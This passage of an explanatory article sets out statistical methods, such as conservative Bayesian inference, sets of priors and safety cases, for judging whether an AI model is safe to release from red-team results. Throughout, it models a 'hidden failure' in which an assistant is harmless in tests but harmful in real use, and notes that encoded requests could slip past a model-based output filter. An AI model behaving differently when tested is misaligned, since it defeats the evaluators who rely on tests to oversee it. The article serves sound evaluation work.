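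Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses much the same mathematics for a different purpose. Salako and Muhammad explain that robustness concerns the gap between the two ends of the range, while conservatism concerns whether the worse end is good enough. Suppose a release requires 95 percent confidence. A range from 80 to 81 percent is robust, but the model fails. With a range from 96 to 99.99 percent, the model passes even though the odds vary widely, from 24 to 1 up to about 10,000 to 1.

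To see how both work, suppose again that the evaluator's 3,000 clean trials are independent, correctly scored and representative of real use.

### Contaminated priors

Suppose she writes down a prior for the harm rate but suspects that it is partly wrong. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, represent this doubt with a class of priors of the form

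π = (1 − c)π₀ + cq

Here π₀ is the prior she wrote down, *c* is the share of it she thinks could be wrong, and *q* is the *contamination*, which can be any distribution in the simplest version. With *c* = 0.1, she keeps nine-tenths of her prior and lets a critic put the last tenth wherever it changes the answer most.

A critic who wants to make the assistant look dangerous needs a harm rate above 0.1 percent. Lower rates make the clean result more likely, so the critic chooses one just above 0.1 percent, at which 3,000 trials have a 5 percent chance of all being clean. The table shows how this choice affects two priors. One is uniform, and the other puts half its probability on a harm rate of exactly zero and spreads the rest evenly.

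| | Uniform prior | Half the probability on zero |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean result under π₀ | 1 in 3,001 | 50% |
| Posterior probability that the rate exceeds 0.1%, using π₀ alone | 5.0% | 0.0017% |
| Lowest value in the class with *c* = 0.1 | 0.015% | 0.0014% |
| Highest value in the class with *c* = 0.1 | 95% | 1.1% |

The same 10 percent doubt makes the first conclusion worthless but leaves the second intact, because the two priors gave the clean result very different probabilities. Under a uniform prior, every number of harmful replies from 0 to 3,000 is equally likely, so a clean result had only a 1 in 3,001 chance. Under the critic's contamination, the chance was 5 percent, about 150 times higher. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds of the contamination by 150, from 1 to 9 to about 17 to 1. Under the other prior, a clean result had a 50 percent chance, ten times its chance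 under the contamination, so the odds of the contamination fall to about 1 to 90.

Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, notes that classes built around one prior become less precise when the data conflict with that prior. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors*, gives an example with *c* = 0.1. The prior for an unknown quantity is a bell curve centred on zero, and a measurement of the quantity has a standard error of 1. If the measurement is 1, the posterior probability of an interval that should contain 95 percent ranges from 94.5 to 95.1 percent. If the measurement is 3, which fits the prior less well, the range widens to 86.1 to 96.3 percent.

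A high upper value can therefore mean that π₀ described the assistant poorly, not that the assistant is dangerous. This happens with the uniform prior, where even 1 percent contamination raises the answer from 5 to 62 percent. But a narrow range doesn't prove that π₀ is right. The second prior gives a narrow range because it assigns a 50 percent chance to the assistant never being harmful, which the evaluator would struggle to defend for a large language model.

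### Restricting the contamination

The evaluator can also limit what the critic may do. Berger and Berliner consider contaminations that keep the prior *unimodal* (having a single peak). Sivaganesan and Berger calculate posterior ranges for several unimodal classes. In the running example, she might require that the density of *q* never increase as the harm rate increases. With the uniform π₀, this lowers the highest value from 95 percent to 5.0 percent.

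The reduction is so large because any density that never rises is a mixture of uniform distributions, each running from zero up to some limit. After 3,000 clean trials, each of these distributions gives at most a 5.0 percent probability to rates above 0.1 percent, so any mixture of them does too. But assuming that the density never rises is a strong assumption. It excludes the belief that failures come in clusters, for instance that the model either refuses encoded requests or complies with all of them, where compliance would produce a harm rate near 1 in 100.

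Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, identify a tension between learning from data and being robust to the choice of prior. In this kind of analysis, the critic chooses the worst prior after seeing the data and can tailor it to them. One remedy is to constrain the probability that each prior gives to the data, but a strong constraint makes learning impossible, and relaxing it makes the posterior brittle again. Suppose the evaluator required *q* to give the clean result the same 1 in 3,001 chance as the uniform prior. The highest value would fall from 95 percent to about 14, but the contamination would keep its 10 percent share after any test, because no result could count for or against it.

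### Deriving the conservative bound

Often the evaluator can't justify any complete prior. With CBI, she states only what she can defend, such as a probability θ that the harm rate is at most some small value ε. In the running example, ε might be 1 in 10,000, a tenth of her limit, *b*. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. Together they form a credal set, and CBI finds the one that gives the least posterior confidence that the harm rate is below *b*.

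Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, prove a general version of the result that also allows for failures. For a clean result, the argument has three steps:

1. The probability θ must lie somewhere between 0 and ε. It supports her claim least if it sits where a clean result is least likely, which is at ε itself. Its contribution is then θ(1 − ε)^n.
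2. The remaining 1 − θ can lie anywhere above ε. Any of it between ε and *b* would support her claim, so the worst prior puts all of it above *b*.
3. Above *b*, it counts against her most where a clean result is most likely, which is just above *b*. Its contribution is then (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n.

Her confidence is the favourable contribution divided by the total:

confidence ≥ θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

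With 3,000 clean trials, (1 − ε)^n is 0.741 and (1 − b)^n is 0.0497. The first is 14.9 times the second, so the test multiplies the odds of θ by 14.9 in the worst case.

| Prior probability θ that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Least confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | 62% | About 5,710 |
| 0.5 | 93.7% | About 3,270 |
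| 0.9 | 99.3% | About 830 |

She would have to justify a θ of at least 0.56 to reach 95 percent confidence from her 3,000 trials. If θ is 0, belief inertia returns, because one of the permitted priors puts all its probability just above her limit. She also cannot claim a limit stricter than ε, however many trials she runs, because the worst prior puts no probability below ε.

Nobody believes the worst prior, which consists of two spikes and treats almost every harm rate as impossible. Pericchi similarly objects that classes of priors defined only by the probabilities of a few ranges are easy to elicit but admit "very wild priors". Salako and Muhammad answer that the constraints, not the spikes, represent the assessor's beliefs, and that a reader who finds the spikes absurd should supply the evidence that excludes them. If the evaluator can also justify an 80 percent prior probability that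 the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, her confidence at θ = 0.5 rises from 93.7 to 97.5 percent. As she adds more such statements about one full prior, the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

A single failure weakens the safety conclusion far more under CBI than under the classical bound. Suppose one of the 3,000 replies had been harmful. The worst prior would then put probability θ on a harm rate of zero. The failure rules out that rate, so her confidence would fall to zero. She can prevent this by justifying a lower limit on the rate, as Zhao and colleagues do when they assume that no car can be perfectly safe because a tyre might burst on a motorway. But even if she could show that the rate is at least 1 in a million, her confidence at θ = 0.5 would be only 2 percent.

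### The worst prior depends on the claim

An evaluator may care more about what the assistant will do next than about its underlying harm rate. Salako and Muhammad calculate the worst-case probability that a system will handle its next *m* demands correctly after *k* clean ones. The prior again has a spike at ε, but the unfavourable spike moves to a rate *y* that satisfies

worst-case probability = (1 − y)^m × (m + k) / k

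With θ = 0.5 and 3,000 clean trials so far, the worst-case probability that the next 1,000 trials are all harmless is about 0.835, and *y* is about 0.00047.

This rate, 0.00047, is less than half the evaluator's limit. A higher rate would cause more failures in the next 1,000 trials but would be improbable after the clean result, while a lower rate would be more consistent with that result but cause less harm. A clean result has a 25 percent chance at 0.00047, so the unfavourable half of the prior has a quarter of the posterior probability. At this rate, there is a 37 percent chance of at least one harmful reply in the next 1,000 trials.

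The evaluator might also want the expected harm rate, for which Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier theorem. The table compares the three claims, all with θ = 0.5 and the same 3,000 clean trials.

| Claim | Location of the unfavourable spike | Least favourable value |
|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below 0.1% | Just above 0.1% | 93.7% confidence |
| The next 1,000 trials will all be harmless | About 0.047% | 83.5% probability |
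| The expected harm rate is low | About 0.053% | 0.019% expected harm rate |

No single prior is cautious for all three, so an evaluator can't choose one "pessimistic prior" at the start of a project and reuse it for every claim. If she used the first prior to predict the next 1,000 trials, she would report 87 percent instead of 83.5. If she used the second to judge whether the harm rate is below her limit, she would report 100 percent, because both of that prior's spikes are below it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that such errors always make the system look safer than the correct calculation would.

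Predictions about many future trials are especially hard to support. Suppose she gives a 50 percent prior probability to the model never being harmful, and doesn't know how to spread the other 50 percent over possible harm rates. As the number of future trials grows, the worst-case probability that all of them are harmless falls towards the 50 percent she started with, so in the limit her clean trials add nothing. This happens because the other half of the prior could always be on a harm rate too low for her test to detect but high enough to cause a failure eventually.

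Salako and Muhammad also measure how many more tests are needed without a full prior. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean tests give a 99 percent probability that the next 46 demands will all succeed. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: up to 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above that. The same claim now takes 46,861 clean tests, about ten times as many. If one test fails, the required totals rise to 9,229 with the full prior and 52,320 with the partial one. They cite Littlewood and Wright's finding that, when developers fix the fault behind a failure, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the count and assume the fix changed nothing than to discard the earlier record.

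### Driving without a fatality

Self-driving cars raise a similar problem, since companies want to claim very low accident rates from limited testing. Zhao and colleagues compare CBI with a study by the RAND Corporation. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. RAND used the classical method to calculate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

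Zhao and colleagues suppose that the company was aiming for a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and use that target as ε. An assessor who was 90 percent sure before road testing that the car met the target would need only 69 million fatality-free miles, while one who was 10 percent sure would need 476 million. A conservative method can require less testing than a classical one because it uses evidence that the classical method leaves out. The assessor can rely on the lower figure only if they can justify being 90 percent sure.

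It also disappears quickly once fatalities occur. After one fatality, an assessor using a uniform prior would need 1.15 billion miles in total to support a limit of 4.12 fatal events per billion miles. Under CBI, the assessor would need 3.88 billion, even with θ at 0.9. With 43 fatalities and a limit of 8.72 per billion miles, the assessor would need 6.4 billion miles with the uniform prior and 79 billion under CBI.

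Zhao and colleagues then ask how much earlier miles count after the company updates the car's software. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles needed at θ = 0.9. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further testing. One who is 99 percent sure needs 19 million more fatality-free miles, and one who is 80 percent sure needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the assessor's strong prior belief was about the old version, and only a weaker belief connects the new version to it.

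AI developers update their models often, so the evaluator faces this problem too. Suppose her 3,000 clean trials were on an earlier version of the assistant, with θ = 0.5. If she is 99 percent sure that the update made it no worse, her least confidence in the new version is 91 percent before any new trials. If she is only 90 percent sure, it is 70 percent. More clean trials on the old version can lower this figure. With 30,000 of them, the 70 percent falls to 17 percent. Such a long clean run would be unlikely even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, so it favours the hypothesis that the old version was far safer than that and the update made the assistant worse. She has to test the new version to raise her least confidence again.

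### When more clean results lower confidence

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. The design effect corrects for correlation of a known size, but an evaluator may be unsure whether her trials are correlated at all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* builds this doubt into CBI by adding one unknown to the model, the probability that a failure follows another failure. If the trials were perfectly correlated, every trial would have the same outcome as the first, and a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 99.9 percent chance of passing a test of any length.

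Call the prior probability of positive correlation *d*. The worst prior attaches it to a harm rate just above the limit and makes the correlation perfect. As long as *d* is no larger than 1 − θ, this changes the bound to

confidence ≥ θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − d)(1 − b)^n + d(1 − b)]

The last term doesn't shrink as *n* grows. In the table, θ is 0.5 throughout. In the last column, θ is the probability that the model is never harmful, so ε is zero.

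| Clean trials | No doubt about independence | 1% doubt, ε = 1 in 10,000 | 1% doubt, ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 93.7% | 91.5% | 93.6% |
| 6,000 | 99.6% | 96.1% | 97.8% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | 71% | 98.0% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 0.2% | 98.0% |

If the evaluator gives perfect correlation between trials a 1 percent prior probability and sets ε at 1 in 10,000, her confidence peaks at around 6,000 trials and then falls sharply. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a clean run of 100,000 independent trials is nearly impossible, so perfect correlation becomes the better explanation. If she can justify a real chance that the model is never harmful, her confidence levels off at 98 percent instead, because such a model would produce a clean run of any length.

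Salako and Zhao find the same rise and fall when the assessor has a complete, continuous prior for the failure rate. They prove that conservative confidence tends to zero if the assessor gives any probability to positive correlation. Doubts about negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate, made no visible difference to the results for failure-free tests.

A small doubt about an assumption can greatly change the conclusion. In an example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0047 percent. If the assessor has a 0.35 percent doubt about independence, the bound rises to 10 percent, about 2,000 times higher.

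A few failures can remove this problem. One harmful reply among thousands of harmless ones proves that the correlation isn't perfect, and after enough further clean trials, confidence can approach certainty. A test with some failures can therefore support more confidence than one with none, though it takes many more trials. If the initial doubt about correlation is large enough, no number of trials is enough.

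Perfect correlation in the model stands in for ordinary mistakes, so an evaluator shouldn't take the result as a reason to stop testing early or hope for a harmful reply. Salako and Zhao mention two such mistakes, unrepresentatively easy tests and a faulty *test oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. For an AI evaluator, the oracle is the judge. She can check for both mistakes by trying harder requests and by giving the judge replies known to be harmful. She should do so before running a long test, because some doubts make the test futile. If *d* were 0.5 in the running example, equal to 1 − θ, 3,000 clean trials would lower her confidence from 50 to 43 percent.

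### What could justify θ for a language model

Zhao and colleagues suggest three sources for θ in a self-driving car. The first is the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, interpreted with some caution. The second is failure-free operation in simulation. The third is a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods even though they can't verify the machine learning that drives the car.

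In an AI assistant, the nearest equivalent to a safety subsystem is a filter that checks each reply before the user sees it. Suppose the model gives a harmful reply to 1 misuse request in 100, and the filter misses 1 harmful reply in 100. If their mistakes are independent, a harmful reply reaches the user for 1 misuse request in 10,000, which is exactly ε. But if the filter is itself a language model, an encoded request might get past both. If the filter misses 10 percent of the model's harmful replies, the rate is 1 in 1,000 and the system just fails. To justify θ, the evaluator needs evidence of how well the filter catches the model's actual mistakes, not how well it performs on average.

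A track record is easier to explain but slow to build. To show with 95 percent confidence that one earlier assistant had a harm rate in use of at most 1 in 10,000, someone would have to examine about 30,000 misuse requests from live traffic and find no harmful replies. If six comparable assistants had all met that standard, the 95 percent lower bound on the share of such assistants that meet it would be 0.61, above the 0.56 that the evaluator needs. This calculation assumes that the new assistant is typical of that group, which is doubtful if it has abilities that the others lacked. The evaluator can't rely on a trend of improvement either. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system can get safer on average over many updates even if some of them make it less safe, and the latest update could be one of those.

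Whatever the source, she must fix θ and ε without using the 3,000 trials, or she would count the same evidence twice. Salako and Muhammad leave open how best to turn varied evidence into these numbers and suggest that assessors could give ranges instead. The least confidence rises with θ, so an evaluator who can only place θ between 0.4 and 0.6 can use 0.4, which gives a least confidence of 91 percent.

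The statement also has to be about the harm rate in real use. In the list of five hypotheses, she gave a combined prior of 70 percent to a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and 5 percent to the hidden failure. Clean trials can't count against the hidden failure, so it affects the bound in the same way as perfect correlation. Her minimum confidence is 89 percent when she includes the hidden failure, compared with 97 percent if she assumes the harm rate is the same in the test and real use. To reach 95 percent with her existing trials and a θ of 0.7, she would have to justify a prior of no more than about 1.3 percent for the hidden failure.

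## Choosing a method and a decision rule

The hidden failure changes the evaluator's answer under every method, but by very different amounts. The table shows what her 3,000 clean trials support. The second column gives the results if the assistant behaves the same way in tests and in use. The third gives the results after allowing for unsafe behaviour that the trials could not have revealed. In most rows, this behaviour is the hidden failure from the list of five hypotheses, in which the assistant is harmless in tests but harmful on half of misuse requests in use. Percentages in the first five rows are harm rates or limits on them, and percentages in the last four are probabilities that the assistant meets its requirement.

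| Method | If tests resemble use | If a hidden failure is possible | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure bound | Below 0.0998% | No upper limit | Independent, correctly scored trials from real use |
| Walley's beta model, *s* = 2 | Below 0.158% | No upper limit | A prior worth only two trials |
| Bound with an untested part | Below 0.0998% | Below 1.1% | Untested kinds make up at most 1% of requests, and the model doesn't recognise tests |
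| Likelihood ratio | Favours 0.05% over 0.1% by 4.5 times | No evidence either way | The choice of which two hypotheses to compare |
| Worst case, cut-off just under 0.0025 | 0.1% | 50% | The true hypothesis is on the list, with a prior of at least 5% |
| Single prior | 98.9% | 92% | An exact prior for every hypothesis |
| Set of priors | 98.9% | 73–97% | A prior of 1–20% for the hidden failure |
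| Contaminated prior, half of it on zero | At least 98.9% | At least 82% | At most a tenth of the prior is wrong |
| CBI, θ = 0.7 | At least 97% | At least 89% | Evidence for θ, and a 5% prior for the hidden failure |

The methods nearly agree when tests resemble use. The only reason they differ on whether the assistant passes is that 3,000 trials are barely enough. With 5,000 clean trials, every limit in the second column would fall below 0.1 percent and every probability would exceed 99 percent. A badly chosen prior can still make the methods disagree. If the evaluator contaminated a uniform prior instead, her lowest probability after 3,000 trials would be 5 percent.

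More trials barely help in the third column, where 5,000 trials would raise the single-prior answer only from 91.9 to 92.4 percent. The remaining differences come mostly from how much prior probability each method allows for the hidden failure. For example, the contaminated prior gives 82 percent because a critic can put the entire tenth of the prior that is in doubt on that failure. An evaluator and a colleague who disagree about the assistant should therefore discuss that probability before they discuss methods.

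### Turning odds into a decision

None of these answers is yet a decision, because none includes the cost of being wrong. Let *L* be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If a needless delay costs 1 unit, deploying has an expected loss of *L* times the probability that the model is unsafe. Delaying has an expected loss equal to the probability that it is acceptable. The evaluator should deploy when the first is no larger than the second, which means that the posterior odds of an unsafe model are at most 1/*L*. Since posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, Kaur obtains the threshold

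likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

Suppose the evaluator starts from even odds between a harm rate of 0.1 percent, which she counts as unsafe, and one of 0.05 percent. Her 3,000 clean trials give a likelihood ratio of 1/4.5, so they justify deployment only if *L*, the ratio of how bad a wrong deployment would be to how bad a needless delay would be, is below about 4.5. If *L* is 100, she needs 9,204 clean trials. With the same *L*, she would need only 915 if both rates were ten times as high, but 92,097 if they were a tenth as high.

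Her prior odds affect the decision as much as *L* does. If she had good reason to start with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the lower rate, the 3,000 trials would justify deployment for any *L* up to about 40, and an *L* of 100 would take about 4,800 trials. For the hidden failure, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many clean trials she runs, so the prior odds don't change. In the list of five hypotheses, the odds of the hidden failure against a model that is never harmful were 1 to 10. If she considered only those two hypotheses, she could deploy only if *L* were 10 or less.

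She can convert any probability in the table into the highest *L* at which it supports deployment by dividing it by the probability that the model fails. A probability of 97 percent supports deployment up to an *L* of about 32, and 89 percent up to about 8. A company that always requires 95 percent has in effect set *L* at 19, whether the product is a recipe assistant or a chemistry assistant.

Using a single *L* also counts all unsafe models as equally bad, although a model that gives harmful responses to one request in 1,000 does far less damage than one that does so for half of them. If the damage rises in proportion to the harm rate, the evaluator should compare average harm rates instead.

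### Rules for a set of priors

Suppose *L* is 10. With a 5 percent prior for the hidden failure, deploying has an expected loss of 0.81 and delaying 0.92, so the evaluator deploys. But if she can only place that prior between 1 and 20 percent, the probability that the model is unsafe ranges from 2.6 to 27 percent. Across that range, the expected loss from deploying rises from 0.26 to 2.74, while the expected loss from delaying falls from 0.97 to 0.73. The better option depends on the prior, so she needs a further rule to choose.

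Under *maximin*, she chooses the option with the smaller worst expected loss. That loss is 2.74 for deploying and 0.97 for delaying, so she delays. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, give this rule a foundation, starting from a thought experiment by Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability fits this preference, because red and black would both need less than an even chance in the second urn, and their chances must add up to 1.

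Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the preference by supposing that people consider a set of priors for the second urn and judge each bet by its lowest expected value across that set. They prove that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if following this rule. Most of the conditions are standard, such as ranking any two options consistently. A less familiar one is that mixing two equally good options never makes a person worse off, since each can hedge against the other. Another is that mixing any two options with the same sure outcome leaves their ranking unchanged.

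Salako and Muhammad point out that conservative Bayesian inference is a special case of maximin. The two options are to accept or reject the software, and a minimum acceptable probability replaces the cost of delay. With θ = 0.5, the worst-case probability that the evaluator's next 1,000 trials would all be harmless was 83.5 percent. She would accept the assistant if she required 80 percent and reject it if she required 90 percent.

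The next three rules remove bad options without always choosing among the rest. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares them:

- **E-admissibility** keeps every option that is best under at least one prior in the set. Deploying is best under the optimistic priors and delaying under the pessimistic ones, so both remain.
- **Maximality** removes an option only if some other option is better under every prior. With two options it gives the same result as E-admissibility, so again both remain.
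- **Interval dominance** removes an option only if its lowest expected loss is higher than another option's highest. The ranges 0.26–2.74 and 0.73–0.97 overlap, so both remain.

The *Hurwicz* rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected losses. The evaluator chooses the weight on the worst, called the pessimism index, from 0 to 1. An index of 1 makes the rule the same as maximin. With *L* at 10, she deploys if her index is below about 0.21.

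| Rule | Deploy when | Result at *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, 5% prior for the hidden failure | *L* is below 11.3 | Deploy |
| Hurwicz, index 0.1 | *L* is below 15 | Deploy |
| Hurwicz, index 0.5 | *L* is below 5.7 | Delay |
| Maximin | *L* is below 3.6 | Delay |
| E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance | *L* is below 2.6 (and delay when *L* is above 38) | Either |

The choice of rule therefore matters only when *L* is between 2.6 and 38. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* defines a choice as objectively rational if every prior in the set supports it, and subjectively rational if it has the better worst case. At an *L* of 2, deploying is rational in both senses. At an *L* of 3, it is only subjectively rational, and a colleague with a 20 percent prior for the hidden failure could reasonably object.

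Such conflicts are common. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) gives the example of an investor who knows what each of several stocks would earn in three economic scenarios but has no idea how likely each is. Five standard decision rules, including maximin and Hurwicz, lead to four different choices of stock.

### Adding a third option

Maximality and E-admissibility can disagree when there are more than two options. Suppose the developer could also release the assistant to a small group. The loss is 0.75 if the model is acceptable, because most users still have to wait, and 3 if it is unsafe. No prior makes the limited release the best option, so E-admissibility removes it. But it is better than full deployment under pessimistic priors and better than delay under optimistic ones, so maximality keeps it.

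Troffaes gives a reason to prefer E-admissibility in such cases. If the evaluator deployed with a probability of one in four and otherwise delayed, her expected loss would be lower than with the limited release under every prior in the set. Nobody would decide a release at random in practice, but the comparison shows that the limited release is a poor choice given these losses.

Interval dominance is even weaker than maximality. Suppose the developer could add a filter that causes a loss of 0.1 from user annoyance if the model is acceptable and reduces the loss from an unsafe deployment only from 10 to 9.9. The filter is worth adding only if the model is more likely than not to be unsafe, which no prior in the set implies. Maximality therefore removes the option of deploying with the filter, but interval dominance keeps it because the ranges of expected loss with and without the filter overlap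 almost completely.

The rule is still useful when abstaining does little harm. Manchingal and colleagues used it to decide when a language model should give a single answer. Their systems did so on 73 to 91 percent of multiple-choice questions, and 89 to 98 percent of those answers were right. When the researchers corrupted the supporting text, the systems gave single answers less often. But a system that abstains can still offer the user several answers, while an evaluator who can't decide on a release in practice delays it.

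The limited release looked poor partly because the comparison didn't count what the evaluator would learn from it. If reliable monitoring of the small group found six harmless replies to randomly drawn misuse requests, every rule in the table would favour full deployment for any *L* below about 58. This assumes that later users will send similar requests, but it shows that a small amount of relevant evidence can settle a decision that the choice of rule left open.

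### Is it right to be conservative?

Releasing a model can do irreversible harm, particularly if the developer publishes the weights, whereas a developer who delays can still release later. The developer also receives much of the benefit of a release, while other people bear much of the harm. These are good reasons for caution, but a precise Bayesian can agree and argue that they belong in *L*. Someone who raises *L* because a mistake would be catastrophic and also judges by the worst prior may be counting the same concern twice. In the running example, switching from the single prior to maximin lowers the threshold for *L* from 11.3 to 3.6, which has the same effect as multiplying *L* by about three.

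A defender of maximin can reply that *L* measures how bad a mistake would be, while the width of the set measures how little anyone knows about how likely a mistake is. The people in Ellsberg's experiment stood to win the same prize from either urn, so their caution had nothing to do with the stakes. This reply is convincing when the evaluator has almost no evidence about hidden failures, but less so when she has a well-supported prior and widens it only to seem careful.

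Delay also does harm that a conservative evaluator may overlook. People who would have benefited from the assistant go without it, and some may use a less safe model in the meantime. If that harm were ten times greater than she first thought, an *L* of 100 would become 10, and the number of trials needed, starting from even odds, would fall from 9,204 to 4,602. The choice of method can also lengthen the delay. Salako and Muhammad needed about ten times as many clean tests with a partial prior as with a uniform one.

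Delay is hardest to defend when it produces no useful evidence. With *L* at 10 and a prior of up to 20 percent for the hidden failure, an evaluator who uses maximin would still choose to delay no matter how many clean trials she saw. When she recommends a delay, she should therefore say what evidence would change her decision.

Conservative rules can also tempt people to narrow the set of hypotheses. The outcome depends on the most pessimistic prior, so a developer who wants to release a model has a strong incentive to get that prior excluded. If the evaluator lowered the top of her range for the hidden failure from 20 to 6 percent, the maximin choice at an *L* of 10 would change from delay to deploy without any new trials. A single prior can be changed for the same reason, but readers can spot the change more easily because they only have to check one number. Kaur recommends that evaluators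 register their harm categories and decision criteria before testing, and argues that only independent evaluation can deal with the conflict of interest. The same precautions would suit the list of hypotheses and the range of priors.

Some philosophers object to using sets of probabilities at all. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines someone who is offered two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. Anyone with a single probability of rain accepts at least one, because A is favourable below 60 percent and B is favourable above 40 percent. But someone who puts the chance of rain between 10 and 80 percent, and judges each bet alone by its worst expected value, refuses both. Applying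 E-admissibility to one bet at a time also permits this mistake.

Elga considers rules that avoid the mistake, such as betting at the midpoint of the range, here 45 percent. He objects that someone who rejected an exact probability for lack of evidence would then have to bet at exact odds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers then found a rule for sets of probabilities that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that he assumed too much about rational choice and that someone with a set of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

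Developers should judge related release decisions together. If the person in Elga's example compares whole plans, maximin selects accepting both bets, because that plan has the highest guaranteed gain. But the example depends on risks that cancel out. Successive models from one developer are more likely to share a hidden failure than to have opposite ones, so refusing several in a row does not necessarily give up a sure gain.

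### A procedure for the evaluator

1. **Set the stakes before testing.** Estimate *L*, including what users will do during a delay, and list every realistic option. If *L* is uncertain, use a range.
2. **Check what access allows.** With random samples from real use and a reliable judge, the zero-failure bound or a likelihood ratio may be enough. Without them, include a hidden failure among the hypotheses. Access to the model's internals can help to judge how probable it is, provided that a positive control shows that the tools work.
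3. **Match the method to the prior evidence.** Use a single prior if a track record supports one, and vary it to check the answer. If the evidence supports only a few statements about the harm rate, use CBI. If it supports only a range, use a set of priors. With less than that, use the worst case to choose the next test.
4. **Calculate the decision at both ends of the range.** If every defensible prior favours the same option, choose it and stop.
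5. **If the ends disagree, look for evidence that separates the hypotheses.** Held-back attacks or a small monitored release will usually help more than further trials of the same kind.
6. **If they still disagree, choose a rule according to what a mistake would do.** Maximin suits a release that the developer can't reverse and that could cause severe harm. Expected loss with a stated prior suits one that the developer can monitor closely and withdraw quickly.

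## Writing the result into an assurance claim

Executives, regulators and outside reviewers will act on the evaluator's conclusion without having run the tests, so they need to know what she claims, what supports the claim and where it could be wrong. A safety case sets this out by splitting one broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked from a published template for an *inability* argument, an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause a particular harm. The top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It is supported by two sub-claims, that the model would not make conventional attackers more capable, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Each further step splits a claim into parts, replaces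 it with one that is easier to assess, or attaches evidence to it. Every step also needs a *side-claim*, which gives the reason for accepting it.

Red-team results form the base of an assurance argument and directly support only a narrow claim. In the running example, they show that none of 3,000 requests drew a harmful reply. To conclude that the harm rate in use is below 1 in 1,000, the evaluator also needs side-claims: that the trials were independent, that the scores were correct, that users will send similar requests, and that the assistant will treat those requests as it treated hers. The last two are linking assumptions, and most of the doubt about her conclusion comes from them.

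### Recording doubts

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby. The team first builds the best argument it can that the system is safe. It then searches for *defeaters*, specific reasons to doubt part of the argument, and judges whether the doubts it can't remove are acceptable. A defeater can contradict a claim, question the quality of the evidence, or accept the evidence but deny that it supports the claim. The hidden failure is the third kind, because it would have produced the same 3,000 harmless replies.

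One hypothetical claim in the cyber case is that the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. Barrett and colleagues record two defeaters: some past attacks went undetected for weeks, and managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown protocol. Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it affects and every claim above it, including the top one, count as unsupported. The team has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the remaining doubt after assessing its risk. The last option is difficult here because nobody can estimate the risk from a type of attack nobody has thought of.

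Developers also have a motive to find their own system safe. Barrett et al. therefore recommend that colleagues outside the team look for defeaters, and that third parties then do the same. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

### Combining probabilities

The seven-day claim depends on seven inputs: three claims supported by evidence, a side-claim for each, and one side-claim that joins them. Barrett and colleagues assign each input a hypothetical probability between 60 and 90 percent and combine the probabilities in two ways. Multiplying them, which assumes the inputs are independent, gives 17 percent. The *sum of doubts* method adds up the probabilities that each input is false and subtracts the total from 1. The total here is 1.5, so the result is negative and counts as zero.

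Barrett and colleagues treat independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum of doubts gives a valid lower limit on the claim's probability however the inputs depend on each other. This limit is a lower probability, the smallest value across every possible pattern of dependence. The matching upper probability is 60 percent, because the whole claim can't be more probable than its least probable part. The probability for this fragment could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 60 percent.

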